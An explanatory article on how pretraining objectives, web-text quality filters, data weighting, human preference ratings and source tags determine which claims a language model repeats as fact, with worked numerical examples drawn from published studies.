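# How human feedback and data curation decide which text a language model treats as authoritative

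## How text, labels and ratings shape what a language model says is true

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude uses these probabilities to write its replies, one word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train the model on trillions of words, much of it web text, by adjusting its parameters (usually billions of internal numbers) until its predictions fit the text. In shorter rounds of training that follow, people, or programs standing in for them, supply examples of good answers and judge the model's own attempts.

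Training text contradicts itself. Pages disagree about the date of a battle or the safe dose of a drug, some are years out of date, and some are jokes. A finished model still tends to give one answer and state it as fact. That answer depends partly on how often each version occurs in the text, and partly on people's choices about which pages to keep, which labels to attach, which answers to rate highly and which answers to record as correct for a test.

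### What the training objective rewards

The first and longest stage is pretraining. Text reaches the model cut into tokens, which are words or word pieces. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the training procedure charges a penalty, the loss, that grows as this probability shrinks. For one document the loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of its tokens, which *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors that begin in pretraining, writes in essentially this form:

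$$L = -\sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. Training shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, then repeats this on more text.

The loss formula uses only the probability the model gave to the token on the page, not whether the text is true. Seattle built the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair. Suppose a model, partway through a sentence about the tower, gives probability 0.6 to "1962" and 0.1 to "1964" (treating each year as one token). If the page has the correct year, the loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If it has the wrong year, the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The wrong year produces a higher loss only because the model gave it a lower probability; if the probabilities were swapped, the correct year would produce the loss of 2.30. Whichever year is on the page, training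 makes that year more probable next time.

If nine of ten such pages give the true year, 1962, and one gives 1964, the average loss is lowest, at 0.325, when the model gives the two years probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that gave the true year 0.99 would do worse, at 0.470. The objective therefore penalises any departure from the proportions in the text, even one towards the truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text doesn't label each statement as true or false and only provides examples of fluent language.

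Models still answer most common questions correctly, which might suggest that training favours truth indirectly. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the correct solution's share of the probability, out of everything his error generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model of 86 million parameters. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it got 48.8%, and results from a related experiment with models of up to 3 billion parameters stayed within a percentage point of 50%. When the consistent falsehood was in the majority, the model followed frequency,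 favouring the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the text was false and in 90% when 80% was false.

These experiments used small models on artificial problems, and the correct answer did slightly beat one false rule that was constructed differently. Still, the result offers a plausible reason why models can learn ordinary facts from web text that contains many errors. The errors vary, so no single wrong version is easy to predict. This would not protect a model from a misconception that thousands of pages repeat in the same form.

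Accurate training text does not prevent errors about rare facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining would produce errors even on a corpus with no false statements. They show that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of error in sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot sort true ones from false ones unless it has seen them often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An accurate source, such as a parish register, may therefore have too little effect on the model if the facts in it appear too rarely in the training text.

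### One claim, from web page to test score

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches a language model's training data for the exact words of its output. When the open model OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the same wording in the training data and displayed matching documents with their web addresses. The match shows where the words occur, but it does not prove that those pages caused the answer. Several steps separate a web page from a model's answer, and someone makes a judgement at each.

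The page has to get into the training set first. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers start from, held around 250 billion web pages in late 2023, far more than anyone can check. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, find the same two parts in every selection method: a function that gives each text a utility score, and a rule that turns the score into a decision. The score might be the estimated likelihood that the text is a Wikipedia article, and the rule might keep everything above 0.9. Quality filters of this sort embody a developer's idea of good text, and what they output is in effect a whole number for each document: zero to drop it, one to keep it, more to repeat it. Calling that number $n_d$ for document $d$, the loss over the whole training set becomes

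$$L = -\sum_{d} n_d \sum_{i} \log P(x_{d,i} \mid x_{d,<i})$$

Curation makes some text count for more by changing how often it appears in the training data. If a filter discards six of the nine correct pages in the ten-page example and repeats the mistaken one so that it appears three times, each year appears three times, and the model minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of 0.5.

Developers deliberately choose, on a large scale, which text a model trains on and how often to repeat it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion, repeating text according to its quality. Some training text may have no human author. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial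 Intelligence, lists roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the pretraining data, so the developers also had to decide what programs should write and which output to keep.

Pretraining uses this mix. Many developers follow it with mid-training, which continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text that they judge worth a second, more concentrated round of training. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in mid-training. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens for mid-training, chosen to improve code, mathematics and general-knowledge answers.

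Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and notes on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, and stopped. The fact was already available after pretraining, and later training led the model to give it as an answer.

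After pretraining, the usual first step is fine-tuning on written answers. This uses the same loss as pretraining but computes it only on the tokens of the answer. Whoever writes the example decides whether the answer to a question about when the Space Needle opened states 1962 flatly, expresses doubt, or names a source. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other models, so people often exercise judgement only in choosing which model to imitate.

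Rating comes next. Raters see two or more answers to the same question and choose one; in the account that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives, they pick the more helpful or accurate. "Or" matters in that sentence. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative on show, and both may be wrong. Some rating forms use an eight-point scale with no middle, which rules out a tie, and developers then commonly reduce the rating to a bare record of which answer won. A slight liking for one answer's tone and a firm objection to the other's false date can end up as identical entries. (Raters also have biases of their own, such as a taste for length.)

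A reward model learns to predict these choices. It reads a question and an answer and produces a single number, $r$, and the standard way of fitting it is the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose answer A is warm and well organised but gives the wrong date for the fair, 1964, while answer B is curt but gives the correct date, 1962. If the reward model scores them 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Training minimises −ln of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. If three in four raters pick A, the best fit scores A higher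 than B by ln 3, or about 1.1. The calculation uses only the raters' choices, so the result is the same whether or not they checked the date.

In reinforcement learning, the model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers choose the questions and the size of the penalty. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation, which Olmo 3 uses, trains the model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Newer recipes also rely heavily on verifiers, which are programs that check an outcome. K2-Horizon describes one scoring the model's work in each of five areas, including search and scientific reasoning. A verifier can test code by running it, but to check the year of a World's Fair it needs a gold answer, which is an answer somebody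 has already marked as right.

Tests also depend on gold answers, and they can affect what a model is trained on as well as how it is graded afterward. The K2-Horizon team chose its mix of pretraining text by predicting how models trained on each mix would score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The people who wrote those questions and answers therefore had some indirect influence on which web pages the model was trained on.

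### Truth, reputation, usefulness and approval

"Reliable" can refer to at least four properties of text across these steps, and a text can have some of them without the others.

Whether a statement is true depends on the world, not on its source's reputation. A misspelt forum post that dates the Space Needle to 1962 is true, and an encyclopedia can misprint the date and still keep its reputation. A source's reputation can rest on general assumptions about that kind of source, such as a government office, or on what third parties report about it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) takes this distinction from research on human credibility, which calls the first presumed credibility and the second reputed credibility.

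A text is useful for prediction when learning its content lowers the loss on other text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) gives the example of a Wikipedia article, which probably helps a model predict more of the web than a 4chan post does. In the paper's experiments, a "reliable" source is one whose statements agree with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the training data. This is a sensible measure, but it only measures agreement within the corpus. If most of the corpus shared an error about the Space Needle, a page containing that error would be more useful for prediction than a correct page.

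Ratings record approval. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and hard-to-quantify preferences, and readers can like an answer for its style without being able to check its content.

The training steps measure different qualities. A filter that selects text resembling Wikipedia measures something close to reputation, or perhaps only a reputable writing style. Pretraining responds to usefulness, and reward models respond to approval. Verifiers with gold answers come closest to measuring truth, but they are only as accurate as the answers people wrote for them.

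### What "authoritative" means for a model

No stage of data curation or training records truth itself, so we define authority by what a model does. A model treats a text as authoritative if it repeats the text's content as fact, or if it follows that text when another contradicts it.

The first half of this definition concerns training text and follows Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who say that a model internalises a document when it treats the content as true in answering related questions. Being able to recite the document is not enough. In their example, a document places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If a traveller asks for directions to the tower, a model that has internalised the document sends them to Rome.

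The second half covers text that a model reads while answering, such as search results. Schuster and colleagues measure it by showing a model two tables that disagree about one detail of an invented person, building or event, so that nothing learned in training can settle the matter. They record the probability of the answer from table A, first without any sources and then with a source named for each table:

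$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

If the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.70 when table A is attributed to a newspaper and table B to a private person, the source preference is +0.20. Authority in this sense is a matter of degree, and a model can treat a text in a prompt as authoritative without having internalised anything.

Schuster and colleagues also tried the quicker method of asking each model which source was more credible. Across 195 combinations of model and source contrast, the stated preference was usually stronger than the preference shown in the model's behaviour and in the same direction, but in 38 combinations it was in the opposite direction.

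## How quality filters choose the web pages a model learns from

Quality filters often discard 90% or more of the web text that developers start with. A filter's standard for good text comes from either a collection the developers already trust or another language model's ratings.

### Reddit votes and GPT-3's classifier

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had the simplest rule. Its developers had tried Common Crawl and found many unintelligible pages, but paying people to sort a whole crawl would have cost far too much. They relied instead on votes that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had already cast for other reasons. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how they followed every outbound link on Reddit that had earned at least 3 karma (roughly, votes for a post minus votes against it). After removing duplicates and cleaning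 the data, they had slightly over 8 million documents, which they called WebText.

OpenAI built WebText, the training set for GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which it took as a hint that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". A hoax that amused a few people could therefore qualify on the same terms as a careful article. OpenAI excluded Wikipedia because so many test sets drew on it.

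OpenAI did not release WebText, but others built a replica, OpenWebText. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found that 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, at 1.5% each. The Reddit users whose votes selected the pages were not representative of readers in general, since 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

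GPT-3, released in 2020, needed far more text than Reddit links could supply, so OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and looked for pages similar to those Reddit users had upvoted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes the procedure, which many later filters broadly follow.

The first step was to assemble good examples from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web, and bad examples from unfiltered Common Crawl. Each example took its label from its collection, so even excellent pages in the crawl counted as bad.

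Next they fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight. It adds up the weights for a page and converts the total to a score $s$ between 0 and 1. A high score means the page probably came from the good pile. They ran the classifier on crawls from 2016 to 2019.

A fixed threshold would have let in only pages much like the good pile, so the developers made the cut partly random. For each page the program drew a number from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and now and then a large one, and kept the page if the number exceeded $1 - s$. With the setting they chose, a page's chance of survival works out as

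$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

The filter always keeps a page that scores 1. The chance of keeping a page falls to 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and about 1 in 512 at 0. The whole procedure reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a loss that Gao (2021) puts at about 98.7% in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*.

The last step set how often each source would appear in training. If a source holds $D$ tokens and makes up a share $w$ of the training mix, each of its passages appears about $wT/D$ times over a training run of $T$ tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Its filtered crawl held 410 billion tokens and made up 60% of the mix, so each passage appeared an average of 0.60 × 300 / 410, or about 0.44, times.

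| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Share of training mix | Times seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

(The published figure for WebText2 doesn't quite fit the formula, which would give 3.5.)

A passage in Wikipedia thus went through training nearly eight times as often as a passage on a web page that had survived the filter. A page picked at random from the raw crawl had about a 1.3% chance of surviving, and surviving pages were seen 0.44 times on average, so the ratio for such a page is roughly 600 to 1. Brown and colleagues based the weights on their own opinion, writing that they sampled more often from "datasets we view as higher-quality". As evidence that the classifier helped, they reported a lower loss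 on a range of other text samples, meaning the model predicted that text better.

Other developers chose similar weights. *Megatron-Turing NLG*, a 2022 model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was trained on Wikipedia 3.2 times, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022). It was trained 3.6 times on OpenWebText2, another collection built from links that Reddit users had liked, and half as often, 1.8 times, on abstracts from PubMed, the index of medical research.

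### What a resemblance score measures

The usual description of these classifiers is that they find web pages resembling the trusted text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this isn't quite right. An ideal classifier would give page $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is how probable such a page is in the reference collection and $p_{\text{web}}$ how probable it is on the web at large. Suppose page A has values of 4 and 1, in some arbitrary unit, and page B has 20 and 20. Page B is five times more typical of the reference collection, yet it scores 0.5 and page A scores 0.8. A page gains as much from being unlike the ordinary web as from being like Wikipedia.

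Researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web pages. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter got stricter. The models' loss on the filter's reference text usually fell at first and then rose. For two of the reference collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the collection worse than models trained on unfiltered text. These results suggest that the filter helps mainly by removing low-quality pages.

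The formula is useful for filtering, but it doesn't directly measure whether a page is correct. A page that wrongly dates the Space Needle to 1964 may differ from a correct page by a single token, and the two would get almost the same score.

### Whose pages get through

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers make a good test because they share a genre, and the researchers could match each school's address to census data.

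Articles from bigger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban places scored higher. Each effect is modest. Doubling local home values goes with one extra percentage point of average score, and so does quadrupling the number of students. But the effects add up. By the published coefficients, a school of 2,000 students in a fully urban county where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees would average about 14 points more than a school of 250 in a fully rural county with $100,000 homes and 15% graduates. Together, all the factors explain only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

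Much of a text's quality score reflects its subject and style. Among student opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher on average than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. A classifier trained to tell news, books and Wikipedia from the rest of the web learns whatever separates them, including political topics and the third person, even if nobody stated that as an aim.

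They also tested whether the filter favors factually reliable news outlets. Using a published list of factuality ratings, they scored about 9,900 articles from reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). The samples were large enough that a gap of about two percentage points between the cumulative distributions would have been significant, so any real difference must be slight, and a poor record for accuracy barely affected an outlet's scores. However, the ratings apply to outlets rather than articles, and unreliable outlets also print true stories, so the test doesn't show how the filter treats a particular false story.

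The filter agreed poorly with other human standards too. Its scores for 12,100 English-proficiency essays correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended much more on the essay question. It also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

Two years later, in *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied ten filters rather than one, six for quality and four for detecting English. They collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page, worked out from that page who ran the site, and scored a different, randomly chosen page from the same site. For most of the filters, they examined which pages would be removed if a developer dropped the lowest-scoring 10%. A group that the filter treated like everyone else would lose 10% of its pages.

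The researchers' version of GPT-3's classifier removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and about 24% of estate agents' pages. When they instead kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers' pages remained. Which occupations ranked highest depended on the reference text. A classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages alone kept 43% of game developers' pages, while one trained on Wikipedia alone ranked prize laureates, sopranos and conductors highest. Pages from lower-prestige occupations fared slightly worse under all five model-based quality filters.

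Nearly every filter favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they have editors and budgets. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages. Geography mattered most in the English detectors. One was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because pages from Eastern Asia often mix languages.

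A home inspector's website might explain why a cellar is damp. A filter that removes a third of such pages leaves a model with less text by practitioners on that subject and a larger share by professional writers. However, *AboutMe* didn't measure accuracy, and many of the estate agents' pages may have been advertising whose removal is no loss.

### Language models as graders

Classifiers built on trusted collections remain in use. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained one that still relied partly on Reddit votes, five years after GPT-2. Its examples of good text included Reddit posts paired with their highest-karma answers. According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French-English models, this classifier filtered the training data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

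Many developers now use a language model to choose good text. The best-documented case is FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama 3 to grade 460,000 random web pages for educational quality on a scale from 0 to 5. They told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

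Grading 15 trillion tokens this way would have been very expensive, so the developers trained a much smaller model to copy Llama 3's grades. The smaller model turns a page into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and predicts the grade from that list. They trained it on 410,000 of Llama 3's grades and tested it on the other 50,000. At the threshold they chose, a grade of 3, it reached an F1 score of 82% (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 100% for perfect agreement). Because the test treats Llama 3's grades as correct, this score measures how well the small model imitates Llama 3, not how well Llama 3 graded the pages.

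Even the small model needed 6,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The filtering produced a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens, with proportionally more text on education, history and politics than the source, and less on business, law, entertainment and travel. The dataset is still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a recent open model trained partly on it, and reports that the threshold removed about 92% of the source text.

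*Data Caricatures* (2025) compares 16 filters, including AskLLM, which prompts a language model to rate data quality, and QuRating, which gives the model four criteria. The rating model in *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to assessing truth, because accuracy is one of its 14 criteria. But a grader that sees only the page can check it only against what the grader learned in training. If that included a common misconception, the grader may well mark down a page that corrects it.

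*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tests how much a web page's quality score depends on its writing style. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia then scored both versions. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two rose by more. The rewritten pages scored higher in all 26 subject areas.

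About 6% of pages that FineWeb-Edu would have rejected passed after being rewritten, a substantial share given that the threshold normally passes only about 8% of text. Some of these pages may have deserved to pass, since rewriting also removes clutter and makes a page easier to learn from. Still, anyone who wants a claim to enter training data can apparently improve its chances by changing how the page is written. The experiment didn't use false pages, so it can't show how often rewritten falsehoods would pass the filter.

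They also asked people to grade 100 of the pages by the same instructions, with three graders for each page. The human grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those from the language model, Llama 3.1, which suggests that the small classifiers trained on its grades also score pages somewhat higher than people would. This gap is probably not typical, however, because the researchers had picked pages where the rewriting made the most difference.

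### The case for filtering, and what the tests test

Developers filter because models trained on filtered text do better on benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each of several datasets. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of the general FineWeb set raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a collection of school science questions. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing earns 25%, and the model went from 8 points above chance to 12. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that filtering significantly improved the results of Google's Gemma 3 models on eight common tasks, compared with training on a random sample of the same web data.

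These are factual questions with answer keys, so a model that scores higher on them gets more facts right. This is evidence that filtering has some effect on accuracy.

Quality filters favor certain pages partly because developers tune the filters to benchmarks. The FineWeb-Edu team chose a threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge benchmarks and on others. Nait Saada and colleagues tried several reference collections and got the best ARC-Easy scores by using ARC-Easy itself as the reference. They conclude that this kind of filtering should count only as a way to align training data with the evaluations. Gao had already found in 2021 that filtering too aggressively could make models worse, and suspected Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people optimize for it.

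Test questions also leak onto the web, and a good filter may select them. *Gaperon* hid benchmark items among ordinary documents and ranked them all with four classifiers. The classifiers that make training most efficient generally also ranked the benchmark items higher, and the paper identifies the *DataComp-LM* classifier as likely to increase the share of leaked items. Some developers search for such overlaps and remove them, so leakage can't fully explain the benchmark gains from filtering.

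Filtering more likely raises a model's scores by increasing the share of relevant text than by removing false statements. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a search of unfiltered Common Crawl for documents that matched keywords from MMLU questions. A language model judged whether each document supported or refuted the official answer. The search found an average of 2.03 supporting documents and 0.14 refuting ones for astronomy, 2.80 and 0.23 for medical genetics, and 5.89 and none for world religions. Supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by more than ten to one in each of these subjects, which leaves a filter few false statements about exam facts to remove. However, this was a brief check on four subjects, and exam facts are seldom the ones that large numbers of people get wrong.

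They also trained models on a sample of about 670 million tokens of raw crawl and on five filtered versions of it, with many passes over the text. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text, given enough passes. They measured loss on three other collections, so this result is again about prediction. If the pattern holds for the whole archive, training without filtering would become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Until then, filtering saves a great deal of computing. They also expect that a model of any size will learn the false claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads it often enough.

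### Eighty forum posts against twenty reference pages

Exam questions can't show what happens when ordinary people and reference works disagree, so here is an invented example. Eighty forum posts say a washing machine's drain hose fits the left-hand port, while twenty pages on manual archives and reference sites say it fits the right-hand port. A model that matched the frequencies in this text would give "left" a probability of 0.8.

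Now a filter keeps 10% of the forum posts and 90% of the reference pages. Under GPT-3's rule those rates correspond to scores of 0.71 and 0.99, so the classifier needn't think very badly of the forum. Eight posts remain against 18 pages, and the probability of "left" falls to 0.31. The developers then repeat the reference pages three times, which makes it 8 against 54, and the probability drops to 0.13. In terms of odds,

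$$\frac{80}{20} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{27}$$

Filtering and repetition together have cut the odds on the forum's answer by a factor of 27, without anyone checking that answer on an actual washing machine.

Suppose the forum was right. The manufacturer's manual contained a misprint, and all twenty reference pages copied it. Curation has then taken a model that would usually have given the correct answer and turned it into one that usually gives the wrong one. (A real model also takes account of context, and might still say "left" when continuing a forum thread. Web addresses attached to the training text can sharpen that kind of separation.)

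Whether the policy helps depends on how often the reference pages are right in disputes like this one. If they are right nine times in ten, curation raises the average probability that the model gives to the truth from 0.26 to 0.80. In the one dispute in ten where they are wrong, it lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.13. With these numbers, curation helps on average if reference pages are right more than half the time, so trusting them is reasonable. But the losses will be concentrated in subjects where the people who know most write on forums and the reference works copy one another.

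The filters described here also score each page by itself, so they can't distinguish independent observations from copies. Eighty owners who each looked at their own machine provide eighty observations, while twenty pages that copied one manual provide only one. Removing duplicates would catch the copies only if their wording overlapped enough.

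## How source names, tags and warnings in the training text change what is believed

Developers use quality filters to decide which documents to train on. They can also attach a source tag, such as a web address or a quality score, to the documents they keep, so that the model may learn how reliable each kind of text is. But they usually strip out the address, author and date while preparing the text, so a biography and a joke about the same person both reach the model as unlabelled text.

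### A test with meaningless tags

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can learn which sources to trust. They used random six-character strings as source tags. Because these strings had no reputation, any difference in how a model treated two tags had to come from the researchers' training.

The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases and wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of short document. One kind asks and answers a question about an alias, such as "What did xyz do? Queen." The other kind is a definition, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "qwerty" is the tag and the rest links the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra. Definitions and questions about the same alias are always in separate documents,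 so the model can use a definition only by storing its content in its parameters.

The first stage of training uses two tags, each covering 1,000 people. Definitions with the reliable tag always agree with the answers, so if one links xyz to Cleopatra, every answer about xyz is true of her. Definitions with the unreliable tag never do, so one might link abc to Socrates while the answers about abc describe somebody who lived in the United Kingdom. The researchers trained on five questions per person and kept the sixth as a test.

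The second stage gives definitions for new people with new aliases, without questions. The tag is the only clue to whether a definition is right. All the new definitions are actually right, so a model that ignored the tags would do equally well on both groups when the researchers later asked about the new aliases.

The model answered more questions correctly about the aliases that came with the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions with fresh tags and aliases, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags, so the model had learned to predict both sets about equally well but made more use of the reliably tagged set when answering questions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from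 later text, although that was not part of the training objective.

Real sources are right some of the time, so the researchers also varied how reliably each tag predicted a correct or incorrect definition. When the tag was right for half the people, it carried no information, and the model ignored it and went by whether a definition fitted the questions. More reliable tags had more influence. At 95% reliability, the model internalised false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one, even though its training data included answers that showed which definitions were true. If this carries over to real text, models will also accept many of the errors made by a source that is right 95% of the time.

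The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. This is partly because the task depends on background knowledge that small models may lack, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. But the effect doesn't require such knowledge, since a much smaller model that the researchers trained from scratch on a number puzzle of the same design showed a weak version of it.

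The effect was clear only when the person's name came last in the definition. When the name came before the alias, the model could hardly answer questions about the alias, whatever the tag. This matches a known weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

Some second-stage definitions carried a third tag that was new to the model. When asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. By that measure, it had learned to discount an unreliable source but not to prefer a reliable source to an unknown one. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. They say they are unsure why the two-stage version differs.

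### Two explanations

One proposed explanation concerns the direction of the training updates. For each document, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. Suppose the model takes a step of size $\eta$ on a definition whose gradient is $g_{\text{def}}$. The loss on a question with gradient $g_{\text{q}}$ then changes by approximately

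$$\Delta L_{\text{q}} \approx -\eta \, g_{\text{def}} \cdot g_{\text{q}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on the definition also improves the answer to the question. If they are at right angles, the model learns the definition but its answer stays the same.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these angles after the first stage, before the second began. The gradients for a definition and its questions were better aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. Training on a definition with that tag would therefore already improve the model's answers more than training on one without it.

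The cause of the alignment is less clear. Training on small batches of documents is known to favour parameter settings at which the gradients of different batches agree. Consistent with this, the tag effect weakened as the researchers enlarged the batches, and it nearly disappeared when a single batch held almost the whole dataset. But the models also did worse on everything with large batches, so this test is inconclusive.

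The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on the tag, and learn to draw mainly on those stored in the way associated with the reliable tag. If it worked out the tag each time it answered, its internal activations should contain traces of the tag. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find them. With the standard word order the probe did no better than guessing, though it succeeded when the alias came before the tag. So in the standard case the tag probably has its effect while the model is learning the claim, not through the model looking up the source when it answers. The model may later be unable to recover the source.

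All this comes from small artificial datasets, and the paper lists a test on real training data as work still to do.

### What junk text costs, and what a marker saves

If a developer labels doubtful text instead of filtering it out, that text may crowd out the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much. They generated biographies of invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work at random, and trained models on them from scratch. Because the details were random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each biography 1,000 times, in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter after seeing each one 100 times.

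Next they diluted the biographies with junk. One-eighth of the training text described the people the model would be tested on, and each of them again appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths came from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that most never appeared. The model stored up to 20 times less about the people it was tested on. Longer training recovered most of this loss, reducing the factor to 3 with 300 exposures and to 1.3 with 1,000.

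When Allen-Zhu and Li added one special token to the start of every useful biography, the capacity lost to junk text at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures the loss disappeared. A biography holds about 48 bits, not counting the name, so at 100 exposures a model with 100 million parameters could store roughly 2 million biographies without junk, 100,000 with junk, and 1 million with junk and the marker. They did not have to tell the model that the marker stood for good text. They argue that putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org on every page would have the same effect, since the model could learn which domains are worth learning from.

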